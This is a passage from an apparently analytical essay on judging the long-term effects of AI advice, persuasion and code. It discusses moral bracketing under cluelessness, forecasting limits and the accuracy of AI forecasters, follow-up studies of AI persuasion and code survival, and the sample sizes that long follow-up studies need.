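The verdicts also depend on what counts as a beneficiary. People seem the natural choice, but a slight delay to traffic can change which people come to exist. Impartial Partially quotes Jesse Clifton, another of the authors, on the problem this creates for the top-down version. One maximal group might include all the happy people who will exist only if we choose A, and another all the happy people who will exist only if we choose B. The first group favors A and the second favors B, so there is no verdict.

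Sorting effects by region of space and time would avoid this. A particular valley in the year 2300 may contain happy people whichever option we choose, and if we have no idea which option is better for the valley, we can set aside the effects on it. But Clifton thinks regions don't seem to matter morally, whereas the people living in them do.

As a judge of the essay, Clifton called its case for the bottom-up version compelling but asked how it would deal with this problem. Alice, for example, will have a happy life if we choose A and won't exist if we choose B. If not existing counts as zero for her, her welfare counts in favour of A, and once we add up everyone like her on both sides, the total is probably indeterminate again. Impartial Partially doubts that someone who never exists has a level of welfare at all, but thinks that if Alice would have a miserable life, that is a reason not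 to create her. If her life might be happy or miserable and we can't say which, we leave her out of the comparison.

The essay also concedes that bottom-up bracketing may leave us without guidance in many real cases, and says that it should give no verdict when people's reasons conflict and nobody can tell which side is stronger. That is reasonable, but it means that bracketing may guide far fewer decisions than the donation case suggests.

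### Bracketing moral theories

DiGiovanni has since proposed metanormative bracketing, a version that drops moral outlooks instead of beneficiaries. Most people give some weight to more than one outlook. You might be mostly convinced by impartial consequentialism with imprecise credences, which can't rule out kicking a puppy, since the kick might inspire a bystander to prevent a catastrophe. But you might also give some weight to following your conscience, which rules it out.

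Averaging the two outlooks doesn't help. Suppose you give consequentialism a weight of 0.9, and under it the kick is worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000 compared with leaving the puppy alone. You give conscience a weight of 0.1, and under it the kick is worth −10. The weighted total runs from −901 to +899, so cluelessness under one outlook leaves the whole decision unsettled. Metanormative bracketing drops consequentialism because it can't compare the two options, so you decide by conscience alone and don't kick the puppy.

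The idea avoids the choice between people and valleys but leaves a similar question about what counts as one outlook. An engineer deciding whether to tell the press about a dangerous design could treat her belief in virtue as a single outlook, or divide it into one that puts honesty first and another that puts loyalty first. DiGiovanni acknowledges that dividing it can change the verdict.

It also doesn't follow that you may ignore the far future. You may give some weight to an outlook on which you should make a best guess about the far future and act on it. Under that outlook you aren't clueless, so you don't set it aside, and the stakes are enormous. DiGiovanni thinks the reasons behind such guesses are too weak for those stakes to dominate, but he allows that someone could reasonably disagree.

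### Defending the way one decides

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, take a different approach, starting with an ordinary decision about when to get up in the morning. Getting up early might make you more productive, and there is a tiny chance that your extra work will influence people for centuries. You would be "several years late for work" if you tried to model all this before setting your alarm.

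Collecting more evidence isn't a general solution, because it takes more time and you are just as clueless about the long-run effects of collecting it. Precise probabilities don't help much either, because nobody can tell extremely small probabilities apart. If getting up early has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of preventing a catastrophe, you should get up early, unless sleeping in has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ of preventing a similar one. Thorstad and Mogensen make the same objection to ignoring tiny probabilities, since you would have to know which ones fall below the threshold.

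Their solution is to ask whether you decided sensibly (procedural rationality) rather than which option was in fact right (substantive rationality). Often the sensible way to decide is to use a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores much of the available information, including any about possible long-run effects. You can then be rational in setting the alarm for seven without any view about whether seven or eight would have better effects over the next thousand years. Bracketing, by contrast, does rank the two options.

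DiGiovanni replies in *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* that we need some reason to think a heuristic works. He identifies two such reasons in their paper. One is that it is sometimes obvious, before any theory, which ways of deciding are effective. He thinks such judgments are extremely unreliable when effectiveness includes effects on the far future. Rules that do well on a small scale may not do well on a vast one.

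The other reason comes from statistics. The average squared error of an estimate, apart from noise that no method can remove, is

error = bias² + variance

where bias is how far off the estimate is on average, and variance is how much it jumps around from one set of data to the next. Suppose a simple rule always assumes that there is no long-run difference, and is always wrong by 2. Its error is 4. A detailed model might be right on average but have a standard deviation of 5, because there are so few data to fit it to. Its error is 25, and the crude rule is better.

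DiGiovanni says this is irrelevant if the trouble is that our models leave out things nobody has thought of. The simple rule's bias might then be 2 or 2,000, and nobody could find out which. This seems right. In medicine you can test a rule of thumb on past cases whose outcomes you know, but there are no past cases that show how a bedtime affected the next thousand years. But the detailed model would leave out the same things, so the objection doesn't favour it over the simple rule.

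Heuristics still have a more modest defence. You would certainly lose hours modelling the effects of when you set your alarm, and nobody has any reason to expect that you would learn which time is better. That seems enough to justify using a heuristic, though it doesn't show that the heuristic leads to a better future.

### What an evaluator could leave out

Kollin and his co-authors write about donations and other altruistic choices, so applying bracketing to AI outputs is an inference from their theory. In the job example, answering "go" had a foreseeable advantage of 0.32 for the woman, and the systematic long-run effects were worth between −0.5 and +0.3, so maximality permitted both answers. If the systematic effects fall on other people and we count those people as a single beneficiary, both versions of bracketing set those effects aside and recommend "go".

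The verdict is fragile in the same way as in the donation case. If the systematic effects ranged from −0.5 to 0, "stay" would be at least as good for the other people on every function. The evaluator would then have to count the effects on them and would reach no verdict. If the evaluator thought of one small benefit that raised the top of the range to +0.01, bracketing would recommend "go" again. A developer who wants to release a product can usually think of such a benefit. Bracketing therefore makes most sense where there is serious evidence on both sides and someone with no stake in the answer has set the range.

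Bracketing also doesn't justify a fixed time horizon. Kollin and colleagues expect it to favour work on near-term problems because we are usually more clueless about distant effects, but they treat this as a general tendency, not part of the theory. They reject discounting as a substitute for bracketing partly because we can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one.

Suppose that when the woman moves, her brother leaves their parents' house and takes over her flat. Living alone might do him good or make him miserable, and nobody knows how to weigh the reasons on each side. Bracketing therefore leaves out the effects on him, even though they occur within weeks. Suppose also that an AI system writes two patches for the software that schedules checks on a tank of nuclear waste, and one patch omits a check that would prevent a leak in two hundred years. If the patches otherwise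 differ only in chance effects that cancel in expectation, bracketing counts the leak in full. An evaluation limited to the next ten years would include the effects on the brother and leave out the leak.

The leak counts only because nothing else about the place is in doubt. Both versions set aside whole beneficiaries rather than single effects, and a reader of the bottom-up essay showed why that matters. Suppose you can have a tasty snack only if you leave broken glass in the ground, where it will probably injure someone in a hundred years. The same act also has large long-run effects that might be good or bad for that person. If you can't tell whether their life will be better or worse overall, you set aside every effect on them, including the injury, and should apparently enjoy the snack.

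Impartial Partially answers that we wouldn't feel clueless about someone who was going to step on the glass tomorrow, so it isn't clear why we should feel clueless about someone who will step on it in a century. If we really are clueless about her, the essay's author accepts that she is set aside, but adds that there are other moral reasons not to injure people. Another reader pointed out that you probably don't know whether the snack will improve your own life overall, in which case you are set aside too.

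The same problem would arise for much AI advice. An evaluator may be confident that a recipe pleased somebody at dinner, but not that it made her whole life better. Dividing lives into short episodes, as Kollin and colleagues suggest, would let the evaluator count the dinner, and perhaps the injury as well.

Which effects are set aside also depends on when the evaluator looks. The effect on the brother is unclear when the system answers, but a year later someone can ask him how he is. An evaluator who waits can therefore count effects that the system had to leave out, including some that would have changed its advice. Bracketing doesn't yet give developers a way to decide whether that information would be worth a year's delay.

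## How far ahead can people and AI systems predict consequences?

Some consequences are hard to predict because the system that produces them magnifies small errors. Weather is the usual example. Suppose a forecaster's picture of today's temperatures is off by e, and the error in the forecast doubles every t days. The forecast then stays useful for about

t × log₂(tolerable error / e) days

Suppose a forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.1 °C, the error doubles every two days, and you can tolerate an error of 3.2 °C. The forecast stays usable for five doublings, or 10 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is only about 20 more days. To forecast a particular day a year ahead, you would have to know today's temperatures to within about 10⁻⁵⁴ of a degree. Prediction is even harder in the real atmosphere, because small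 disturbances grow faster than large ones.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes two views of how predictable history is. "Radical sceptics" hold that tiny changes can send a society off course, and that nobody can detect those changes or predict whether anything will bring it back. "Moderate meliorists" reply that many processes correct themselves, which makes some outcomes predictable.

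The formula applies only where errors compound, and only while they are small. Once a weather forecast is as wrong as a guess based on the season, it can't get much worse, and forecasters can still use the seasonal guess. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The formula underestimates how far ahead people can predict anything controlled by a thermostat, since a room that starts at 15 °C and one that starts at 25 °C both end up at 20 °C. It overestimates how far ahead they can predict pure chance, where better measurement doesn't help. Nobody has measured how quickly errors double in predictions about a career or a marriage, so applying the formula to people's lives is at best an analogy.

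### A cost that is easy to foresee thirty years ahead

An effect can be predictable even when it is decades away. Suppose an AI system advises a man to put $100,000 into an index fund for 30 years, and an otherwise identical fund charges half a percentage point less a year. If the cheaper fund grows at 5% a year after fees, it would leave him with 100,000 × 1.05³⁰, or about $432,000. The recommended fund would grow at 4.5% and leave him with about $375,000. The advice would cost him about $57,000, or 13% of what he would have had in the cheaper fund.

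Nobody knows whether the market will return 5%, but the comparison hardly depends on it. The more expensive fund leaves the investor about 14% worse off if the cheaper one grows at 2%, and about 13% worse off if it grows at 8%. The market's unpredictable returns affect both funds equally, so the difference between them stays predictable.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) built an experiment on this principle. Participants saved a fixed amount each period and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index. Each provider took a fee β from every contribution and a share α of the final value, so someone who contributed x per period ended up with

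(x − β)(1 − α) × (a factor that depends only on the index)

The last factor is the same for both providers, so which one is better depends on x and not on how the index moves. Suppose one provider charges 1 per contribution and 10% at the end, and the other charges 4 per contribution and 5% at the end. For contributions of 50, the first is better, because 49 × 0.9 = 44.1 is more than 46 × 0.95 = 43.7. For contributions of 100, the second is better, because 96 × 0.95 = 91.2 is more than 99 × 0.9 = 89.1.

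Participants in a study by Greubel and colleagues found it hard to choose the better provider, and a chatbot could sway them either way. Compared with no advice, the share who chose the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher when the researchers told the chatbot to promote it, and 29.3 points lower when they told it to promote the worse one. An evaluator can mark advice that promotes the worse provider as bad as soon as the chatbot gives it, without waiting until participants retire.

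The evaluator can still foresee only a sum of money. The $57,000 goes to the fund company's staff and owners, and an impartial evaluator has to count them too. The evaluator also can't tell from the calculation what the man would have done with the money.

### Predicting how lives turn out

Career advice is harder to judge than fund advice because an individual life is much less regular than compound interest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which 160 teams predicted six outcomes for children at age fifteen and their families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children from birth and had collected thousands of facts about each family by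 the time the child was nine. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if you always guessed the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is under 3% smaller. A simple benchmark model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners.

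Those results are from 2020, and today's AI systems are far more capable, but a better model can't extract information that the data don't contain. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

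This is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict how life will go for the woman with the job offer, but it matters less for evaluating the advice. The teams were predicting outcomes, whereas an evaluator wants to know what difference an answer makes. Doctors can't say which smokers will get lung cancer, but they know that smoking makes it more likely. Similarly, one answer could be clearly better for people on average even if no one could predict any individual's future.

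### Forecasts of up to 25 years

Few people have made precise forecasts for decades ahead that were later scored. In 1988, Tetlock and colleagues collected some by asking 13 forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they put similar questions to 34 forecasters, and also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

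They used a version of the Brier score that counts the squared error once, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Lewis's forecasting example counts it twice. They compared people's forecasts with a rule that gave every case the same probability, equal to how often such changes actually happened. The rule had an unfair advantage because nobody in 1997 knew that frequency.

| | Frequency rule | Non-experts | Experts |
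|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In forecasts 25 years ahead, the experts on nuclear weapons had half the error of the frequency rule. On average they gave a probability of 72% to the cases where a country became a nuclear power, and 9% to the cases where it didn't. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, and by 25 years people's error on these was only about an eighth lower than the rule's.

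So people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, which the radical sceptics had thought impossible, but the evidence is thin. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, and the forecasts came from only four experts on the subject in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters some chance of being right.

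They also point out that forecasts can be checked against only one course of history. The 1997 experts gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the non-experts gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had, the experts would have scored worse, so nobody can tell from the record whether they judged the risk well or were lucky.

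### What AI forecasters can do

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve soon. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a running test that uses only questions about the future, so no system can have seen the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others come from data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise. In 2024, superforecasters, who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments, still clearly beat the best AI system.

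By July 2026, superforecasters' lead over AI systems had mostly disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with an old measure of human performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the Institute agrees that the comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

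The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. It scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported a score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

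A system that matches superforecasters may still add little to what a crowd already knows. Dominus (2026) analyzed the ForecastBench market questions and found that, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested (527), none had demonstrably beaten the market price they were given with each question, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

For long-run effects, the forecasts' horizons matter more than the rankings. The spring questions on Metaculus all resolved between January and May 2026, so they tested forecasts a few months ahead at most. ForecastBench collects forecasts for each data series at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years, but it began in 2024, so none of its forecasts for three years or more have come due. The Cassi system that ranked so well in July dates from 10 May 2026, so only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts on the data series could have counted by then.

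Long-range forecasts can be fully tested only by waiting for the outcomes. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. Testing AI systems this way is harder still, because the system that made the forecasts will be long obsolete when the results come in, so a good score in 2036 would be evidence about a model from 2026.

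### Forecasting what difference an action makes

Few of these questions ask what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists such conditional questions among the main things AI forecasters have yet to master. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had probably improved since but were still behind top superforecasters.

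Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead people about the effect of a choice. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that 70% of people who move for a certain kind of job will be content in ten years, compared with 60% of those who stay. People who move may have been more confident to begin with, and that could explain some or all of the difference. To isolate the effect of moving, the forecaster has to compare movers and stayers who are alike in other ways. Ten other yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would be unreasonable to ask a person to work through but would take an AI system fairly little computation. The comparison still isolates the effect only if the ten variables include the ones that influence both whether people move and whether they are content later.

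Checking a prediction about the effects of a choice is harder than making one, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can observe the effect of a change by reloading a saved game, changing exactly one thing and playing on, as many times as they like. This should at least show how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary forecasting questions, though a game has far fewer surprises than a real city.

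Forecasters have also struggled to predict progress in AI. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. This difficulty makes the long-run effects of AI advice harder to forecast, because they depend heavily on what AI systems become.

### Would better forecasters make evaluators less clueless?

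Better forecasters would do very little to reduce simple cluelessness. A forecaster a thousand times better might trace the effects of the woman's drive to work for a little longer, but not through three generations of altered conceptions. As now, the evaluator could leave those later effects out of the expected value but couldn't tell which answer was objectively better.

A good forecaster might even move effects from simple to complex cluelessness, as the discovery about grandchildren does in Yim's example. Each such mechanism that an AI system discovers gives the evaluator another reason to expect a long-run effect in a particular direction. With more reasons to weigh, the evaluator would be better informed but might well feel less sure what to conclude.

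Forecasting is more promising for complex cluelessness, because it usually involves regular causes. If an assistant sends people to big cities, any effect on the number of births is more like the effect of the fund fee than like the weather on a given day. A forecaster could estimate that effect over twenty years, and someone could eventually check the estimate. But whether a smaller population is better depends partly on events centuries away, on which no forecaster has a record, and partly on whether it is good in itself that more happy people exist, which forecasting can't answer. An AI forecaster may also identify outcomes that nobody had conceived of, but it can't determine how many others remain.

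Tetlock and colleagues report the meliorists' argument that anyone who gives a forecasting record over months or decades no weight on a question about a century must be certain that the skill stops working. That seems right, but the skill may add little to forecasts that long. Experts on nuclear weapons showed better judgment than others at shorter range, but this had no visible effect on their longest forecast. Asked in 1997 about nuclear war within a hundred years, they gave an average probability of 40%, and everyone else gave 42%.

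An evaluator may not need a forecast that good. In the job example, maximality permitted both answers only because the systematic effects of "go" might be as bad as −0.5, which outweighs its advantage of 0.32. If forecasts showed that the worst case was −0.3, two-fifths less bad, the total would be at least +0.02 on every probability function, and maximality would permit only "go". If most of the pessimism in the −0.5 estimate concerned births, rents and wages over the next twenty years, evidence from those years could show whether it was justified.

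## What happens when the effects of AI advice, persuasion and code are tracked over time?

So far, researchers have tracked the effects of AI advice for a few weeks, of AI persuasion for up to ten months, and of AI code for about a year. Nobody has tracked the effects of AI answers for twenty years, because the AI systems that people now ask for advice haven't existed that long.

### Advice

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,302 British adults each talked to the model for 20 minutes. The researchers divided them into nine groups. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked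 for concrete suggestions or included personal details. The ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a second survey.

By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, but 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies said the same. The hobby group may have been right, since the model made suggestions in those conversations too, and it is easy to try a new board game. But neither figure measures how many people did something they wouldn't have done anyway. A man who already plans to see his doctor, hears from an AI system that he should, and then goes can truthfully report that he followed the advice.

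In the job example, researchers who surveyed people who heard "go" would find that 60% had moved, although the answer raised the probability of moving by only 20 percentage points. To measure that influence, they would have to compare these people with similar people who got different advice, preferably using data more reliable than participants' memories. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

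The trial also combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.04, so any lasting difference was probably small. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than people who hadn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. It may only mean that people who act on suggestions tend to be those whose lives are improving anyway.

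This trial is much better evidence about long-run benefit than the ratings in *When AI Gives Advice*, where nobody checked how the advice turned out. But it compares one conversation with another, so it can't show whether advice is better than no conversation or worse than talking to a friend. It also can't show what happens when people get bad advice, because a filter blocked replies that a second model flagged as harmful. And three weeks is very short for judging a career decision, since the woman with the job offer would have only just handed in her notice.

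Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report better results over six weeks in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. They gave some of 486 American college students an app called Flourish, in which a chatbot talks to users about their feelings and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. The other students went on a waiting list. By the sixth week, the students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive mood and their loneliness had fallen faster, but there was no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

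The waiting list makes this an easier test than the British trial. If students felt better because they expected to, or because they had taken up something new, the improvement would still be credited to the app. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares, but researchers without these ties collected the data. The students still had the app when they answered the last survey, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last without it.

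An advice system may also change how people seek advice, a systematic effect that could add up over millions of users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a Google model every day for five days. One group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no information about them. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the model, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. The two groups without the questionnaire profile also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice.

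That could be the beginning of dependence, or it could disappear by the following week. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they gave their last survey right after the fifth conversation. They also had no group that went without AI, so they couldn't separate the effect of talking to a model from the effect of thinking about relationships every day for a study.

### Persuasion

Researchers have followed persuasion for longer, mainly because it is easy to ask people the same question again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with an AI system for nine minutes on average. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the change in their opinions remained. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, based on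 a follow-up two months later.

The longest follow-up so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and human persuaders, including world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, used text chat to try to change people's minds about British policy issues. Among the people who later came back for the follow-up, the AI systems had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale and the humans by 7.3. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' effect to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

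These figures don't fit a constant rate of decay. If 40% of an effect survives each month, only about 0.01% is left after ten months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly, perhaps because most people return to their old opinion while a few change their minds permanently. About a third of the participants didn't come back, though the researchers found that this didn't explain the AI systems' remaining advantage over humans.

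Some conversations may have longer-lasting effects. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an AI system led people through a conversation meant to make them more aware that they could be wrong. Their gain in intellectual humility was the same two weeks later as immediately afterwards. But with 400 participants, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of about half the gain.

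Even if someone's opinion reverts completely, the effects of what they did in the meantime may last. Hackenburg and colleagues ran another experiment in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7. When the researchers offered people another £1 some four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. But the charity still had the money from the first round, so an evaluator who checked only whether people were still more generous would wrongly conclude that the conversation no longer mattered.

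In all of these experiments, the researchers set up the persuasive conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other users who had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

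Part of the reason is that 40% of the people in the first group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But repetition doesn't seem to have helped much either. Users in the third whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those in the third with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The effect was larger for people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey (0.099) than for those who had given it one in the week before (0.059). We would expect this if the effect of each argument faded within days, though Velez and colleagues warn against treating these comparisons as causal.

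They also had some people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect of these conversations fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks, so about 60% remained.

This should make us less worried that a developer could quietly change what everyone believes by changing its chatbot's instructions. But a small average shift can still have large consequences. Velez and colleagues estimate that eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have moved about 1% of votes in an imaginary referendum. Some elections are decided by smaller margins, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

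### Code

Code seems easier to track than people, because a project's code repository records every later change. The most important question for a project is whether code written now makes later work harder. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Then 75 others, working without AI, each had to extend someone else's code.

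Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the second task took, the quality of the final code, how thoroughly the developers tested it or how productive they felt. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. The researchers randomised which code the second developer received, but not who had used AI to write it. Developers who preferred working with AI could do so, and this group contained more beginners in the programming language. The experiment took place within about fourteen weeks, and each piece of code changed hands only once.

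Problems in code may build up over many changes. Borg and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which He and colleagues examined 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After projects adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, they produced code much faster, but the code became more complex and set off more automated warnings.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) measured how long AI-written code lasts before somebody changes or deletes it. For at least five months, the study tracked 648,959 lines that AI agents and humans had added to 215 open-source projects. At any given time, a line from an agent was about 17% less likely to be modified than a human line in the same project, when each batch of changes is weighted equally.

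This may not be good news. People leave code alone because it works, but also because nobody uses it or nobody understands it well enough to change it. Survival also doesn't measure how the code affects people. The slower patch for the hospital's booking program could stay in place for years while wasting a few seconds of every patient's time.

Findings about how long AI-written code survives depend on how researchers analyse the data. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) returns to the same projects and compares 88 ways of analysing them. Code from agents that work under close human supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that carries out whole tasks alone, the result depended on the method. Of 22 analyses across projects, 15 showed Devin's code being modified sooner than human code when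 every line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did after allowing for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Kelly's objection to studies of neighbouring countries applies here too.

Some choices that seem minor changed the results. About a third of the human lines were in folders for machine-generated code or code copied from elsewhere, which projects tend to replace all at once. Including them raised the share of human lines that somebody modified from 30% to 50%. In another analysis, the researchers used keywords to infer why people had changed the code. One keyword was "auth", which also matched the "Co-authored-by" label that agents add to their work. This made it look as though developers did far more preventive maintenance on agents' code than on human code.

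Xia and Miller followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, in the longest study that Rahman and colleagues review. They found that agents' code was replaced at about the same rate as human code but needed more bug fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result on bug fixes depended on how they classified the changes. It is therefore still unclear whether code from AI agents needs more repair than human code, even after about a year of tracking with a complete record of every edit.

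### Why longer follow-up is hard

Suppose researchers give one version of an assistant to n people and another version to n others, and the versions' average effects on some outcome differ by d standard deviations. Because of chance differences between the two groups, the measured gap has a standard error of √(2/n). For an 80% chance of getting a result that is significant at the 5% level, d has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for n gives

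n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Researchers need 64 people per group, or 128 in total, to detect a medium-sized effect of 0.5. Borg and colleagues aimed for 128 but got 75. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000.

Luettgau and colleagues didn't do a formal calculation of this kind. They assigned people equally to nine groups, so only about 256 were in the hobby group. Even with some 2,000 people in the comparison group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more.

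Effects become much harder to detect as they fade, because halving an effect quadruples the number of people a study needs. If a conversation shifts attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, researchers need about 125 people per group to detect the shift immediately afterward. If 14% of the effect is left ten months later, they need about 6,300 per group.

Participants also drop out. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year, only 11% are left after ten years, so a study that needs 6,400 per group at the end has to start with about 60,000 per group. The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. Someone who follows advice to move to another city is more likely to lose touch with the researchers, so the study would tend to lose the people whose lives the advice changed most.

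Other influences also accumulate. Suppose an answer permanently raises people's annual incomes by $1,000, while unrelated events add an independent change of similar size each year. These unrelated changes add up like a random walk, so the differences they create between people grow with the square root of time. Researchers therefore need ten times as many people to detect the $1,000 benefit after ten years as after one, even though the benefit hasn't shrunk.

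Studies need fewer people if they record each person's answer at the start. If the correlation between people's first and last answers is ρ, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, a study needs about a fifth as many. This adjustment is probably how Velez and colleagues could measure an effect as small as 0.034 with about 2,600 people, since their standard error was less than half what a raw comparison would give. But if the correlation has fallen to 0.3 after ten years, adjusting reduces the number needed by only 9%.

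The comparison group will also change over time. If half of its members get the same advice from another company's assistant, the difference between the groups halves, and the researchers again need four times as many people to detect it.

An effect too small to detect without 320,000 participants can still matter. If annual incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000, an effect of 0.01 standard deviations is worth $400 a year per person. For an assistant with 100 million users, that would be $40 billion a year.

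A large developer has enough users to run such an experiment but lacks information about their lives. It can collect a rating within seconds and see whether people keep using the product, but it can't see whether they are glad they moved. To find out, it would have to survey them for years or link their conversations to tax and medical records, and many people would have good reasons to refuse.

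## When can a short-term measure stand in for a long-term outcome?

An evaluator who can't follow people for ten years can use a proxy measure, something observable soon that stands in for the outcome that matters. Medical researchers often do this. A cancer trial, for example, may measure whether tumours shrink because finding out how many years the patients live would take too long.

Relying on a short-term measure sometimes goes badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, who were the patients the drugs helped most as judged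 by the short-term measure.

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

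### The condition for a valid proxy

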